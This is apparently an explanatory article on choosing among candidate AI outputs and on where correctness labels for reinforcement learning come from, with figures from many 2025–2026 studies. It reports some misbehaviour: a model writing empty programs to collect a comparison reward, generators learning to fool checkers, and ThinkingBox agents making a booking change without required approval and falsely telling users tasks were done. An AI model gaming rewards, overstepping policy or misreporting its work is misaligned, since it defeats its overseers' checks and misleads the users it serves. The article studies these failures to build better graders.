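Their results suggest that pairing alone isn't enough. They use five untrained judges, each of which compares two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness. On 150 AIME problems, with GPT-5.2 as the generator and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge, this method's accuracy was 82.7 percent. Accuracy fell to 69.3 percent when the judge was instead asked five times per pair which solution was better overall. It was 78.0 percent when the judges used the same five aspects but assessed one solution at a time. On this test, asking specific questions therefore improved accuracy more than comparing solutions in pairs did.

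### One, two or all of them?

The 2025 experiments by Toshniwal and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because the same model chose among the same 64 candidates in each case.

| Method | Model calls | Rounds | Candidates in one prompt | Candidate texts read in total | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each one separately | 64 per set of verdicts | 1 | 1 | 64 per set of verdicts | 69.1 |
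| Knockout in pairs | 63 | 6 | 2 | 126 | 72.1 |
| Knockout in groups of up to 16 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 68 | 72.1 |

Comparing candidates improved accuracy, but group size didn't affect it. Larger groups take far fewer calls and finish sooner, because they need fewer rounds and each round has to wait for the one before. Context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, limits group size. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens including its own reasoning, so Toshniwal and colleagues gave it summaries of the solutions, at most 16 at a time.

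A weaker model may cope less well with a long list. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats on an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. At each step, the 9-billion-parameter model proposed eight commands and judged them itself. The agent completed 50.0 percent of its tasks without this judging, 51.0 percent when the model read all eight commands together, slightly more when it scored them separately, and 54.8 percent when it compared every pair. The judging took about 600 output tokens per run for the full list, 7,000 for separate scores and 125,700 for pairs.

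Replacing the judge helped much more than changing the format. The agent completed 68.0 percent of the tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol read all eight commands together. Kang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate that stronger judge's pairwise verdicts, which raised the small model's result from 54.8 to 57.1 percent. They used supervised learning because nobody had labels for which command was best. Reading all the candidates at once looks like the best choice for a model that can do it well, while comparing pairs can help a weaker model if the extra computation is acceptable.

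### Answers that can't be counted

Like proofs, reports and lists can't be tallied in a majority vote, but an aggregator can still combine them. Databricks researchers did this in *KARL* (2026), which describes an agent that searches document collections to answer questions. They used reinforcement learning to train the agent to search, then simply prompted the same model to aggregate.

The agent answers a question several times in parallel. The aggregator receives only the final answers, which keeps its prompt short, and it can run more searches before writing its own answer. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.9 with one attempt to 64.1 with three, 67.5 with ten and 68.1 with 20. There was little improvement beyond 15 attempts.

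The gain was largest on questions about a company's internal notes, where the score rose from 35.7 to 49.0 with 20 attempts. Answers to these questions get credit for each relevant fact they contain. If one attempt contains three of ten facts and another contains four different ones, an aggregator can return all seven. With five attempts, the aggregator's answer was better than all five on 23.7 percent of these questions. Partial credit makes it easier to improve on every attempt here than on a mathematics problem, where combining parts of wrong solutions may not produce a correct one.

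On a benchmark whose answers are short names or facts, voting was possible, and a trained scorer did better than aggregation. The scorer was a small model that predicts the chance of success from a partial attempt. It was added to a version of the agent trained for that benchmark, where it guided the search and then weighted the votes. This method reached 70.4 percent with 17 searches, while aggregation reached 69.5 percent with 20 attempts.

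Final answers can omit evidence that an aggregator needs, but the complete record of a long task may not fit in its prompt. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives the aggregator tools for looking through the attempts. The aggregator starts with a summary that includes the number of steps in each attempt, retrieves the final answers, and checks them against what the searches returned. Its instructions are to combine verified parts if no attempt is fully reliable.

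### Using criticism to improve the candidates

A verifier that explains its verdict can help improve candidates as well as rank them. For example, if it finds that a program fails on empty input, the generator can use that finding to write a better program. Tomihari and Ichikawa built a method that does this using prompts rather than training.

The model first derives a list of requirements from the problem and judges whether each candidate meets them, with "unknown" as a possible verdict. If the best candidate scores too low, or too many verdicts are unknown, the model writes three more candidates. One repairs the best candidate, one repairs the runner-up and one takes a new approach. New programs must compile and pass the public tests. The model then chooses among the original winner and the new candidates that remain.

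On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B produced only wrong candidates for 117 of the 1,055 problems. The method solved 18 of these, but it also returned a wrong answer on 18 problems for which the original pool contained a correct one. It therefore solved 938 problems, the same number a perfect selector would have solved from the original candidates. With Qwen3-32B, it solved seven problems that had no correct candidate and failed on eight that had one.

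Across eight benchmarks and two models, this method beat selection without repair in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three. The largest gain was from 53.0 to 57.1 percent, on science questions. Most of the other differences were about a percentage point or less and came from single runs. Repair can produce correct answers that were missing from the original candidates, but the system returns them only if it selects them in the final step.

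### Training the generator and the selector together

A selector trained on stored candidates may fall behind if the generator keeps improving. Singh and colleagues avoided this by training one model to both write and compare candidates. At each step, the model writes several programs, and tests determine which are correct. The test results provide the reward both for writing the programs and for comparing them, so the comparison training needs no additional labels.

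The model rates both programs in a pair, and the software converts each rating to a score v between 0 and 1. Each program has a label y, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a score is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the pair is the average of the two rewards. For example, scores of 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for a wrong one give a reward of 0.9.

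Without the 0.2 limit, the model learned to score every program near 0.5, which always earned half the reward. Garg and colleagues had a similar problem with ratings that bunched in the middle. The limit prevents the model from scoring everything near 0.5 but, like the match reward, discourages it from reporting real uncertainty, since a score of 0.6 never earns anything.

The researchers found a second problem when they included pairs in which both programs were wrong. The model could earn the full comparison reward by writing empty programs and then correctly rating them as wrong. They now use only pairs with at least one correct program.

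To make the comparison fair, both methods used eight outputs per problem. Ordinary training used all eight to write programs, while joint training used four to write programs and four to compare them. On one version of LiveCodeBench, choosing among 16 programs with 32 comparisons gave 53.9 percent, against 47.4 percent for a model trained to score programs separately. Training on fresh programs also worked better than training on programs stored from the original model. Stored labels are convenient, but using them can reduce accuracy somewhat when the generator is changing.

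In that method, each program's reward still depends on whether it is correct by itself. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) rewards candidates for how useful they are to an aggregator. The model writes several candidates, the software forms different sets from them, and the model writes a few final answers from each set. Only those final answers are checked against the key. A candidate's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

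Suppose the aggregator is given two of three candidates at a time, and succeeds 75 percent of the time with A and B, 50 percent with A and C, and 25 percent with B and C. The average is 50 percent, so the pairs have advantages of +0.25, 0 and −0.25. Each candidate gets the average advantage of the pairs that include it, which is +0.125 for A, 0 for B and −0.125 for C. A's advantage is positive even if its own answer is wrong, because it helped the aggregator find the right one. This could encourage the model to try different approaches instead of writing the same likely solution every time.

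Hamid and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and compared it with one trained by GRPO using the same amount of computation. In the best cases, their model was 11 times as efficient at turning extra samples into coverage, and performed 15 percent better when it also aggregated them. The method can't rely on stored labels, because the checker has to judge new final answers throughout training.

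## Where do correctness labels come from at scale?

Training a selector takes many correctness labels. For AggLM, Zhao and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, which left roughly five million solutions to mark as right or wrong. Paying people to grade that many individually would be impractical. Labels become affordable when the same human work, such as an answer key or a set of tests, can be reused to grade any number of solutions.

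### Matching a final answer

The simplest method compares a candidate's final answer with an answer key. The generator is prompted to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. The checker extracts the answer, removes spaces, currency signs and thousands separators, and compares the result with the key. For the coat problem, it would reduce "$100.00" to 100.

Mathematical answers often need more than this, because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number. A symbolic checker turns the key and the candidate's answer into expressions, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. For example, it accepts (x + 1)² when the key is x² + 2x + 1. Toshniwal and colleagues labelled their mathematics candidates with a checker based on Math-Verify, an open-source library of this kind. One comparison usually takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing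 once somebody has written the key.

A common error is to reject a correct answer. A parser may not recognise that "x > 2" and "(2, ∞)" describe the same set, or that "3 and −3" means the same as "±3". No program can decide for every pair of expressions whether they are equal, so any checker must leave some pairs undecided. *RLPR* (2025) notes that edge cases are hard to write rules for and that existing checkers handle them inconsistently.

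Suppose four of eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, but the checker rejects one of the four because of its format. The other three get an advantage of +1.29, while the rejected answer gets −0.77, the same as the four wrong ones. A generator can adapt by learning the format the checker accepts, which does little harm. The same error is worse when training a verifier because it labels sound reasoning as wrong.

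Questions with known answers are plentiful, but many of the answers don't suit rule-based checking. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 773,000 school mathematics questions from Chinese educational websites and 638,000 college exam questions covering at least 48 subjects. Only 60.3 percent of the mathematics questions and 45.4 percent of the exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH.

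### When the reference answer is written in words

A model can compare answers like these with the reference answer. Su and colleagues gave a judge model the question, the last step of the candidate's solution and the reference answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. The judge had to answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

Grading an answer against a reference is much easier than verifying it without one. To grade "the reaction is exothermic" against the reference "it gives off heat", the judge only has to check whether the two mean the same thing, without working out what the reaction does.

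Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every training output takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a smaller one. They used the large judge to train a generator on 40,000 questions, with four outputs per question, and kept all 160,000 of the judge's verdicts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those verdicts. The outputs varied widely in quality and formatting because the generator changed during training.

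The table shows the percentage of test questions that new generators answered correctly after training on increasing numbers of questions, with rewards from either a rule or the small judge. Before training, the generator scored 43.4 percent on mathematics and 15.0 percent on the exam questions.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge | Exam questions, rule | Exam questions, judge |
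|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

With the rule, the generator eventually got worse as the amount of data grew. The paper doesn't test why, but the rule's errors are a possible cause. The rule accepted an output only if it contained the reference answer word for word, so it rejected correct paraphrases and accepted outputs that listed several possible answers or mentioned the right one before settling on another. More questions also meant longer training, which gave the generator more chances to learn whatever satisfied the rule. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the extra training.

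The comparison also favours the judge somewhat. Su and colleagues scored the test answers with the same 72-billion-parameter model whose verdicts they had used to train the small judge, so a generator trained to score well with the small judge would tend to score well on the test too. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the generator trained with the rule fell nearly ten points below its earlier score on the exam questions.

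How far to trust the numbers depends on how well the judge agrees with people. In the conference version of the work, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report high agreement with human graders when the judge has a reference answer. Suzuki (2026), in *SNLP2026*, a talk about that version, gives the figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.857. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

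where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If the judge and the human graders each accept 30 percent of answers, they would agree by chance 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent of the time. A kappa of 0.857 then means that they actually agree on about 94 percent of answers. That is good enough for most training, although six errors in every hundred labels is a high rate by the standards of answer matching on plain numbers.

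The judge can also give a "soft" reward, equal to the probability it assigns to a match, instead of 1 or 0. Soft rewards improved results on the exam questions with two of the three training algorithms tested in the 2025 version and made almost no difference with the third. According to Suzuki, about 9.8 percent of the soft rewards on a set of mathematics training data fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so most were close to 0 or 1. Suzuki also points out that a small judge trained on one range of outputs may be easy to fool once the generator's outputs move outside that range.

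Other developers have made similar choices. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes using rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction following and model judges for science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, the judges beat plain Math-Verify by an average of 2.0 percent. *General-Reasoner* introduces a large set of questions with verifiable answers in fields other than mathematics and code.

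*RLPR* computes the reward from the generator's own token probabilities, without a judge. After the generator has written its reasoning, the software replaces the generator's answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the generator assigns to each reference token. The reward is the average of these probabilities, so a two-token reference with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 gives a reward of 0.75. Averaging keeps long references from scoring low just because they are long. But the reward also depends on wording, since a generator that assigns a high probability to "exothermic" may assign a low one to "gives off heat".

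All of these methods need a reference answer. Su and colleagues could use exam questions because experts had already written the answers for another purpose. For a new field, somebody would have to write reference answers.

### Running tests on code

Many different programs can correctly solve the same problem, so the label comes from running the program. A checker runs it on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The program usually gets a label of 1 only if it passes every test. This takes seconds for a short program and can take much longer for a large project.

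Programming contests are a good source of tests, but many contest problems circulate without them. Ma and colleagues built the missing test suites in several steps:

- A language model wrote possible inputs for the problem.
- The software ran several solutions believed to be correct on each input, and kept the input only if a large majority of them gave the same output. That output became the expected one.
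- From the remaining inputs, it chose those that caught the most wrong programs while the correct ones still agreed.

The finished suites averaged 60 tests per problem. When the reference solutions disagreed on an input, often one of them was wrong or the problem allowed several correct outputs. Discarding those inputs keeps the labels cleaner, but it also pushes the training data towards problems with exactly one correct output.

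A program that fails on 1 percent of possible inputs would pass 60 randomly chosen tests with a probability of 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. Choosing inputs that have caught other wrong programs helps a great deal if new programs fail on similar inputs, but less if they make unfamiliar mistakes. The share of wrong programs that pass also tends to grow as generators get stronger.

Tests can also fail a correct program, for example because it runs slightly too slowly or prints an extra space. Toshniwal and colleagues found that training with labels from tests was noisier and stopped improving sooner than training with labels from mathematics.

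Tests of database queries are even less thorough. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into SQL, the language most databases use. The usual checker runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and accepts the model's query if the results match. Suppose the question is which customers have spent more than 100 dollars in total. A query that looks for a single order above 100 dollars is wrong, but it returns the right names if every customer in that database who spent more than 100 dollars in total also placed an order above 100 dollars.

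This affects BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark on which people score 92.96 percent and the best leaderboard entry had reached 82 percent by August 2026. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish matching results from matching meaning, and add that a reward based on results can't detect whether a query used the background knowledge supplied with the question. They had experts check a new training set, BIRD-Platinum, and also changed the reward. With both changes, reinforcement learning raised a single model's accuracy above the human level. Frontier models scored in the mid-80s at a much higher cost per query, so in this case it was apparently worth paying experts to fix the labels.

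### Checking a formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language in which a user can state a theorem and write a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. An accepted proof therefore shows that the formal statement is true, whereas a program that passes its tests can still fail on an untested input. Checking a proof typically takes seconds or minutes.

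Lean also needs only the problem statement, not an answer key, so it can label attempts at problems that nobody has solved. Answer matching and tests built from reference solutions can't do this.

The weak point is the statement. Suppose someone formalises the coat problem by declaring the original price p to be a natural number and writing

if p × (80/100) × (120/100) = 96, then p = 100.

This is wrong even though it looks right, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. 80/100 is therefore 0, so the left side of the equation is always 0 and the condition can never hold. Anything follows from a false condition, so a prover could also prove that the coat cost 7 dollars. That proof would be valid and Lean would accept it, so a training system that used Lean's result as a label would reward a wrong answer.

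A mistranslation can also make a statement false. No attempt can then succeed, so the mistake only wastes computation. An impossible condition like the one above is more harmful because it leads to undeserved rewards.

As a simple precaution, the system can ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone, which would expose the error in the coat problem. It can also look for false statements by trying to prove their negations. It has to reject proofs that contain "sorry", which Lean users write to leave a gap, because Lean only issues a warning and continues as though the proof were complete.

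None of these precautions shows that a statement means what its author intended. Someone has to check that by reading the statement or comparing it with a separate translation of the same problem. The number of usable tasks therefore depends largely on how quickly people or models can produce faithful formal statements. The tasks are also limited to mathematics, software with a precise specification, and other problems that can be stated in formal logic. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a sorting program always sorts, but not that a report is well argued.

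### Checking the records an agent leaves behind

Much office work has no final answer to match. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent succeeds only if the right amount goes to the right account and nothing else changes. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades agents by checking the records they leave behind.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe how it works. Each task starts with a copy of a fictional company's databases, a set of tools for reading and changing them, a policy manual and a customer or employee played by a language model. The agent talks to this simulated user and calls the tools. When it finishes, the software compares the databases with the state that the task's designers specified. The result is

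V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m,

where each check c is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. One failed check makes the whole product zero, so an agent that issues the right refund but also opens a duplicate ticket gets nothing. The agent may take any route to the right state.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), published on Microsoft's site, describes a traveller who asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for this change, but in 15 of 20 attempts the open model Qwen3.8-27B made it without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveller that everything was done. In another case, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the database field was still empty. A grader that read only the conversation could easily have accepted both.

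The same check can serve as a reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark, then ran it 20 times on each of the benchmark's 507 tasks. The counts before and after training come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's training release.

| Result on 507 tasks, 20 attempts each | Before training | After training |
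|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

Kundu and Milletari report the same rise from 38 to 107 tasks. On the hotel booking, the trained model left the reservation and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts, and every record was correct in 19 of them.

Coverage over 20 attempts (the last row) fell slightly, from 89.35 to 87.97 percent, so a perfect selector would have done no better with the trained model than with the original. Training made the model succeed more consistently, but not on more tasks. PyTorchKR reports that the Microsoft team interprets this to mean that the model concentrated on approaches that already worked and lost some rare ones.

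A model with a higher average success rate can also be less reliable. The trained model averaged 60.78 percent, compared with 58.31 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, more than twice as many as the trained model did.

It is less clear how far the improvement would carry over to other kinds of work. PyTorchKR found that Microsoft's blog post described the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, while the notes published with the code described only new tasks in the same domains. Microsoft did not release the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't check which description is right.

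### How end-state labels go wrong

For 477 of the 507 tasks, the check does not cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it incorrectly still passes. The other 30 tasks add a requirement for the final message, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel, and a language model judges whether the agent met it.

Each task also has only one accepted final state. Li and colleagues left out requests that an employee could reasonably resolve in more than one way, because the check would mark some good resolutions as failures. Excluding these requests keeps the labels accurate but removes the cases that call for the most judgement.

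The simulated user is another source of error. If it invents an order number, the agent may fail even though it made no mistake. Two judge models examined 19,390 of the simulated user's replies and flagged 6.33 percent as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags and found no such claims in the 60 unflagged replies they checked, so the true rate may be nearer 3 percent. The share of flagged replies ranged from 0.39 percent in conversations with one agent to 23.88 percent with another, so a comparison between agents could be less fair than the average suggests.

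Software failures should not be labelled as task failures. If a database crashes during an attempt, a label of 0 would penalise actions that did not cause the crash. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers a version of ThinkingBox packaged for other developers, specifies that such failures are reported separately and never count as failed tasks.

### What an environment takes to build

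With end-state checks, nearly all the human work comes before the first label. The five fictional companies in ThinkingBox together have 103 database tables, 163 tools, 45 reference documents and about 12,000 words of policy. Each task also needs its own records, a list of facts that the simulated user may reveal, and a correct final state. Reviewers inspected every case by hand to make sure that the policy allowed a clear resolution, that the tools could carry it out, and that the end-state check rejected an agent that did nothing.

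Reuse spreads this work over more labels. As a made-up example, suppose one company takes 400 hours to build and each task takes four more. A hundred tasks would then take 800 hours, or eight hours each. The ThinkingBox training run made 50 updates, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, so it scored 7,200 attempts on 187 tasks, or about 39 per task. At eight hours per task, each label would take roughly 12 minutes of human work. Reusing the tasks in ten runs would reduce that to about one minute.

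Producing these labels also takes more computation than matching a number against an answer key, because every attempt is a full conversation. In ThinkingBox, a typical task takes the agent four to nine actions, and a second model plays the user. The training run used 24 H100 GPUs.

Some finished tasks also turn out to be too easy or too hard for GRPO to learn from, so Li and colleagues first ran the untrained model several times on each task. If it succeeded k times in n attempts, they described its unknown success rate with the distribution

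Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½).

This avoids concluding from a few failures that a task is impossible. For example, after eight failures in eight attempts, the distribution still gives a 24 percent chance that the true success rate is above 8 percent. The team sorted tasks into bands by their most probable difficulty and dropped those that most likely had a success rate below 8 percent or above 90 percent. For the main run, it also had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks to help tell hard tasks from broken ones. A developer should therefore expect to build more tasks than any one model can use, and more of them will become too easy as the model improves.

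### Outcomes that arrive later

For some questions, the label doesn't exist yet. If a model estimates the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the label will cost almost nothing to collect, but spending more can't make it available before March.

Old questions avoid the wait, but a model may have read about the outcome in its training data or may find it through a search tool. To prevent this, a developer can use questions that were settled after the model's training data ends and block pages published after the question was asked. The window of usable questions is then fairly short, and it moves with every new model. Wording can also cause errors, for instance when a question asks about a "ceasefire" and the outcome is a truce that one side denies.

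A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, even when the outcome is recorded perfectly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60 percent, and one forecaster says 60 percent while another says 90. Under squared error, the 60 percent forecast has an average loss of 0.24 and the 90 percent forecast has an average loss of 0.33. But the event happens 60 percent of the time, and then the overconfident forecast gets the better score. It would take about 43 independent questions like this for the average difference in loss to reach twice its standard error. Related questions provide less information, since a hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same surprise.

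Laboratory measurements have a similar delay, and each one costs money. When a model proposes a molecule, someone has to make and test it before it can be labeled, which can take days or months. These labels are valuable for questions that scientists haven't answered yet, because nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

Measurement errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed molecules work, and the test detects all 10 but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the rest. That gives about 50 false positives, so only about one positive in six is correct. If the errors are random, repeating the test on the positives would remove most of the false ones and take only about 60 more tests. Repeating it doesn't help if the same impurity causes the error each time.

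Developers can rarely use sources like these when they need a new label for every output at every update. The sources are better suited to building a stored dataset, from which a verifier can learn to predict the outcome. The verifier's estimate can then replace the measurement during training, though this introduces errors.

### How the sources compare

The table below ranks costs only roughly because they depend heavily on the task. It lists the cost of preparing a task separately from the cost of each further label where the two differ a lot.

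| Source of labels | Cost | Delay | Typical error | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | Very low once a key exists | Under a second | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form; accepts lucky ones | Questions with a short, definite answer |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Low per label; experts must write the references | Seconds | Misreads paraphrases; a generator may learn to fool it | Most factual questions with a known answer |
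| Tests on code | Low per label; good tests take work | Seconds to hours | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs | Programs with clearly specified behaviour |
| Proof checker | Low per label; formal statements take skill | Seconds to minutes | The statement may not mean what its author intended | Mathematics and precisely specified software |
| End state of a simulated workplace | High to build; moderate per attempt | Minutes | Misses false reports to the user; rejects other reasonable outcomes | Office tasks that change records |
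| Resolved forecasts | Low | Days to years | One outcome reveals little; wording can be disputed | Questions about future events |
| Laboratory measurement | High for every label | Days to months | Measurement noise, especially when successes are rare | Physical and biological questions |

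## When is reinforcement learning on ground truth feasible?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for nearly every new output, so it works only if labels can be computed soon enough and cheaply enough. The model also has to succeed at least occasionally. The labels can contain some errors, but not ones the model can learn to exploit, and the reward has to measure what the developer wants.

### How many labels, and how soon?

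Even a small training run uses a lot of labels. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. Each step used eight attempts at each of 32 questions, so a run of 200 steps needed 51,200 labels. A program can compare that many numbers with an answer key in very little time, but an expert who spent one minute on each would need about 850 hours.

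Delay is a separate problem from cost. Even if a laboratory could run all 256 tests for one step in parallel and return the results in a day, 200 steps would take 200 days, because the model has to learn from one batch before it writes the next. Training a selector on stored candidates would require only one round of laboratory tests.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate some delay between generating an output and training on it. Hou split each batch of 256 outputs into 32 small updates, so the last update used outputs the model had generated 31 updates earlier. With clipping, which limits how far training can push a token's probability on old data, final accuracy was between 52.1 and 53.8 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for ordinary training. Without clipping, it fell to between 46.3 and 49.1 percent. Labels that arrive a few dozen updates late are therefore probably still useful, though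 Hou did not test longer delays.

A developer can also reserve a compute-intensive checker for doubtful cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a system that runs a small model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer.

### The model has to succeed sometimes

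GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output gets the same reward. If the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group carries any signal is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
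| 0.08% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 18.3% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | more than 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

Hou's model started with a success rate of 0.08 percent on a prompt that described the answer format but gave no examples. At that rate, only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would have provided a training signal. Most failures had little to do with arithmetic. The model included the required answer tags in 62.6 percent of its outputs, but often filled them with fragments of web code or repeated the question there. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3 percent without training or new labels.

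Hou also trained the model on a prompt with only the question and a request to box the answer. Accuracy with this prompt started at 0.23 percent, so the first batch of 256 outputs would contain less than one correct answer on average, and learning depended heavily on luck. One run reached 8.9 percent after 80 steps and the other 1.3 percent.

The formula overestimates the share of groups that carry a signal if it uses an average over questions of mixed difficulty. Suppose a model never solves half of the questions and solves each of the others 36.6 percent of the time. Its average is still 18.3 percent, but only 49 percent of groups of eight carry a signal. In the first batches of Hou's two standard runs, 72 and 44 percent of groups did.

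There is direct evidence that groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are useless for training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still influenced it. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't establish cause, since a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway.

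Larger groups help, but they take more compute. At a success rate of 0.08 percent, each group would need about 870 attempts for half of the groups to carry a signal. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 on a model with 104 billion parameters. Training progressed fastest per update with groups of 32, but fastest in elapsed time with groups of 8. DAPO replaces uninformative groups, but only after generating them in full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this computation by predicting each question's difficulty before the model attempts it.

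Reinforcement learning needs a signal, but a signal isn't always enough. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports on 156 problems on which a model improved slowly. With groups of eight, each of these problems contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for problems the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the slow problems contributed at least as often as the average problem the model learned. Perhaps some of their rare successes were lucky answers, which would give the model little to learn from.

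### Why a selector gets a signal more often

If one of eight candidates is correct, even a random choice succeeds one time in eight. In a group of 16 random choices, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (7/8)^16, or 88 percent, and the chance that all 16 succeed is negligible.

Now suppose the generator solves the underlying problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer trained the generator directly, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts would carry a signal. Finding a correct candidate for the selector also takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the developer can reuse that candidate in many training sets. In the sets that Toshniwal and colleagues built, between one in 16 and half of the candidates were correct, so between 64 and almost 100 percent of groups of 16 random choices would carry a signal.

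When a selector chooses correctly by luck, training still strengthens the reasoning that preceded the choice, even if that reasoning was flawed. This should average out over many sets if careful comparison succeeds more often than guessing. The selector's initial accuracy can also be below chance if it tends to choose a common wrong answer.

If no candidate is correct, the selector learns nothing, because every choice gets a reward of 0. Selector training can therefore use problems that the generator rarely solves, but not those it never solves. Chen and colleagues also discarded problems with no correct solution when they trained models to judge single solutions, because they considered those problems beyond the model's current ability.

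### How much random error can training tolerate?

If a checker's errors are random, the average rewards for correct and wrong outputs differ by

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns more slowly as J falls but still reaches the same final performance as long as J is positive. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. For the average judge in Iyengar's tests, J is 0.93 − 0.51 = 0.42. Training with this judge would be slower but still work, provided its errors were random.

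Some experiments are consistent with this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on the 500-problem subset of MATH with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is limited or there is a penalty for drifting from the starting point.

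Accepting wrong answers can do more harm than rejecting correct ones. In a test on code with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were acceptances of wrong programs and 16.0 when most were rejections of correct ones, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### The same faulty checker in two jobs

Hou's main experiment compared training and selection by using the same damaged checker for both. One version of the checker reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. Another checked only whether the output had the required tags, not whether the answer was correct.

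For selection, the untrained model generated 32 candidates for each of 512 questions, and the damaged checker picked one candidate per question. For training, the same kind of checker supplied rewards for 80 steps, and an undamaged checker then graded the trained model on 1,319 test questions. The table shows accuracy and the share of the possible gain that remained. Where there are two numbers, they come from two runs.

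| Checker | Selection, % correct | Selection, gain kept | Training, % correct | Training, gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2 | 100% | 44.4 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1 | 57% | 42.1 and 45.9 | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7 | 14% | n/a | 61% and 83% |
| Format only | 21.3 | about 1% | 26.0 and 22.5 | 30% and 16% |
| None | 20.9 | 0% | 18.3 | 0% |

A technical failure interrupted the main test, so the figures for training with 30 percent of verdicts reversed come from a separate set of 1,024 questions, after 60 training steps. On that set, training with 10 percent of verdicts reversed kept 99 percent of the gain.

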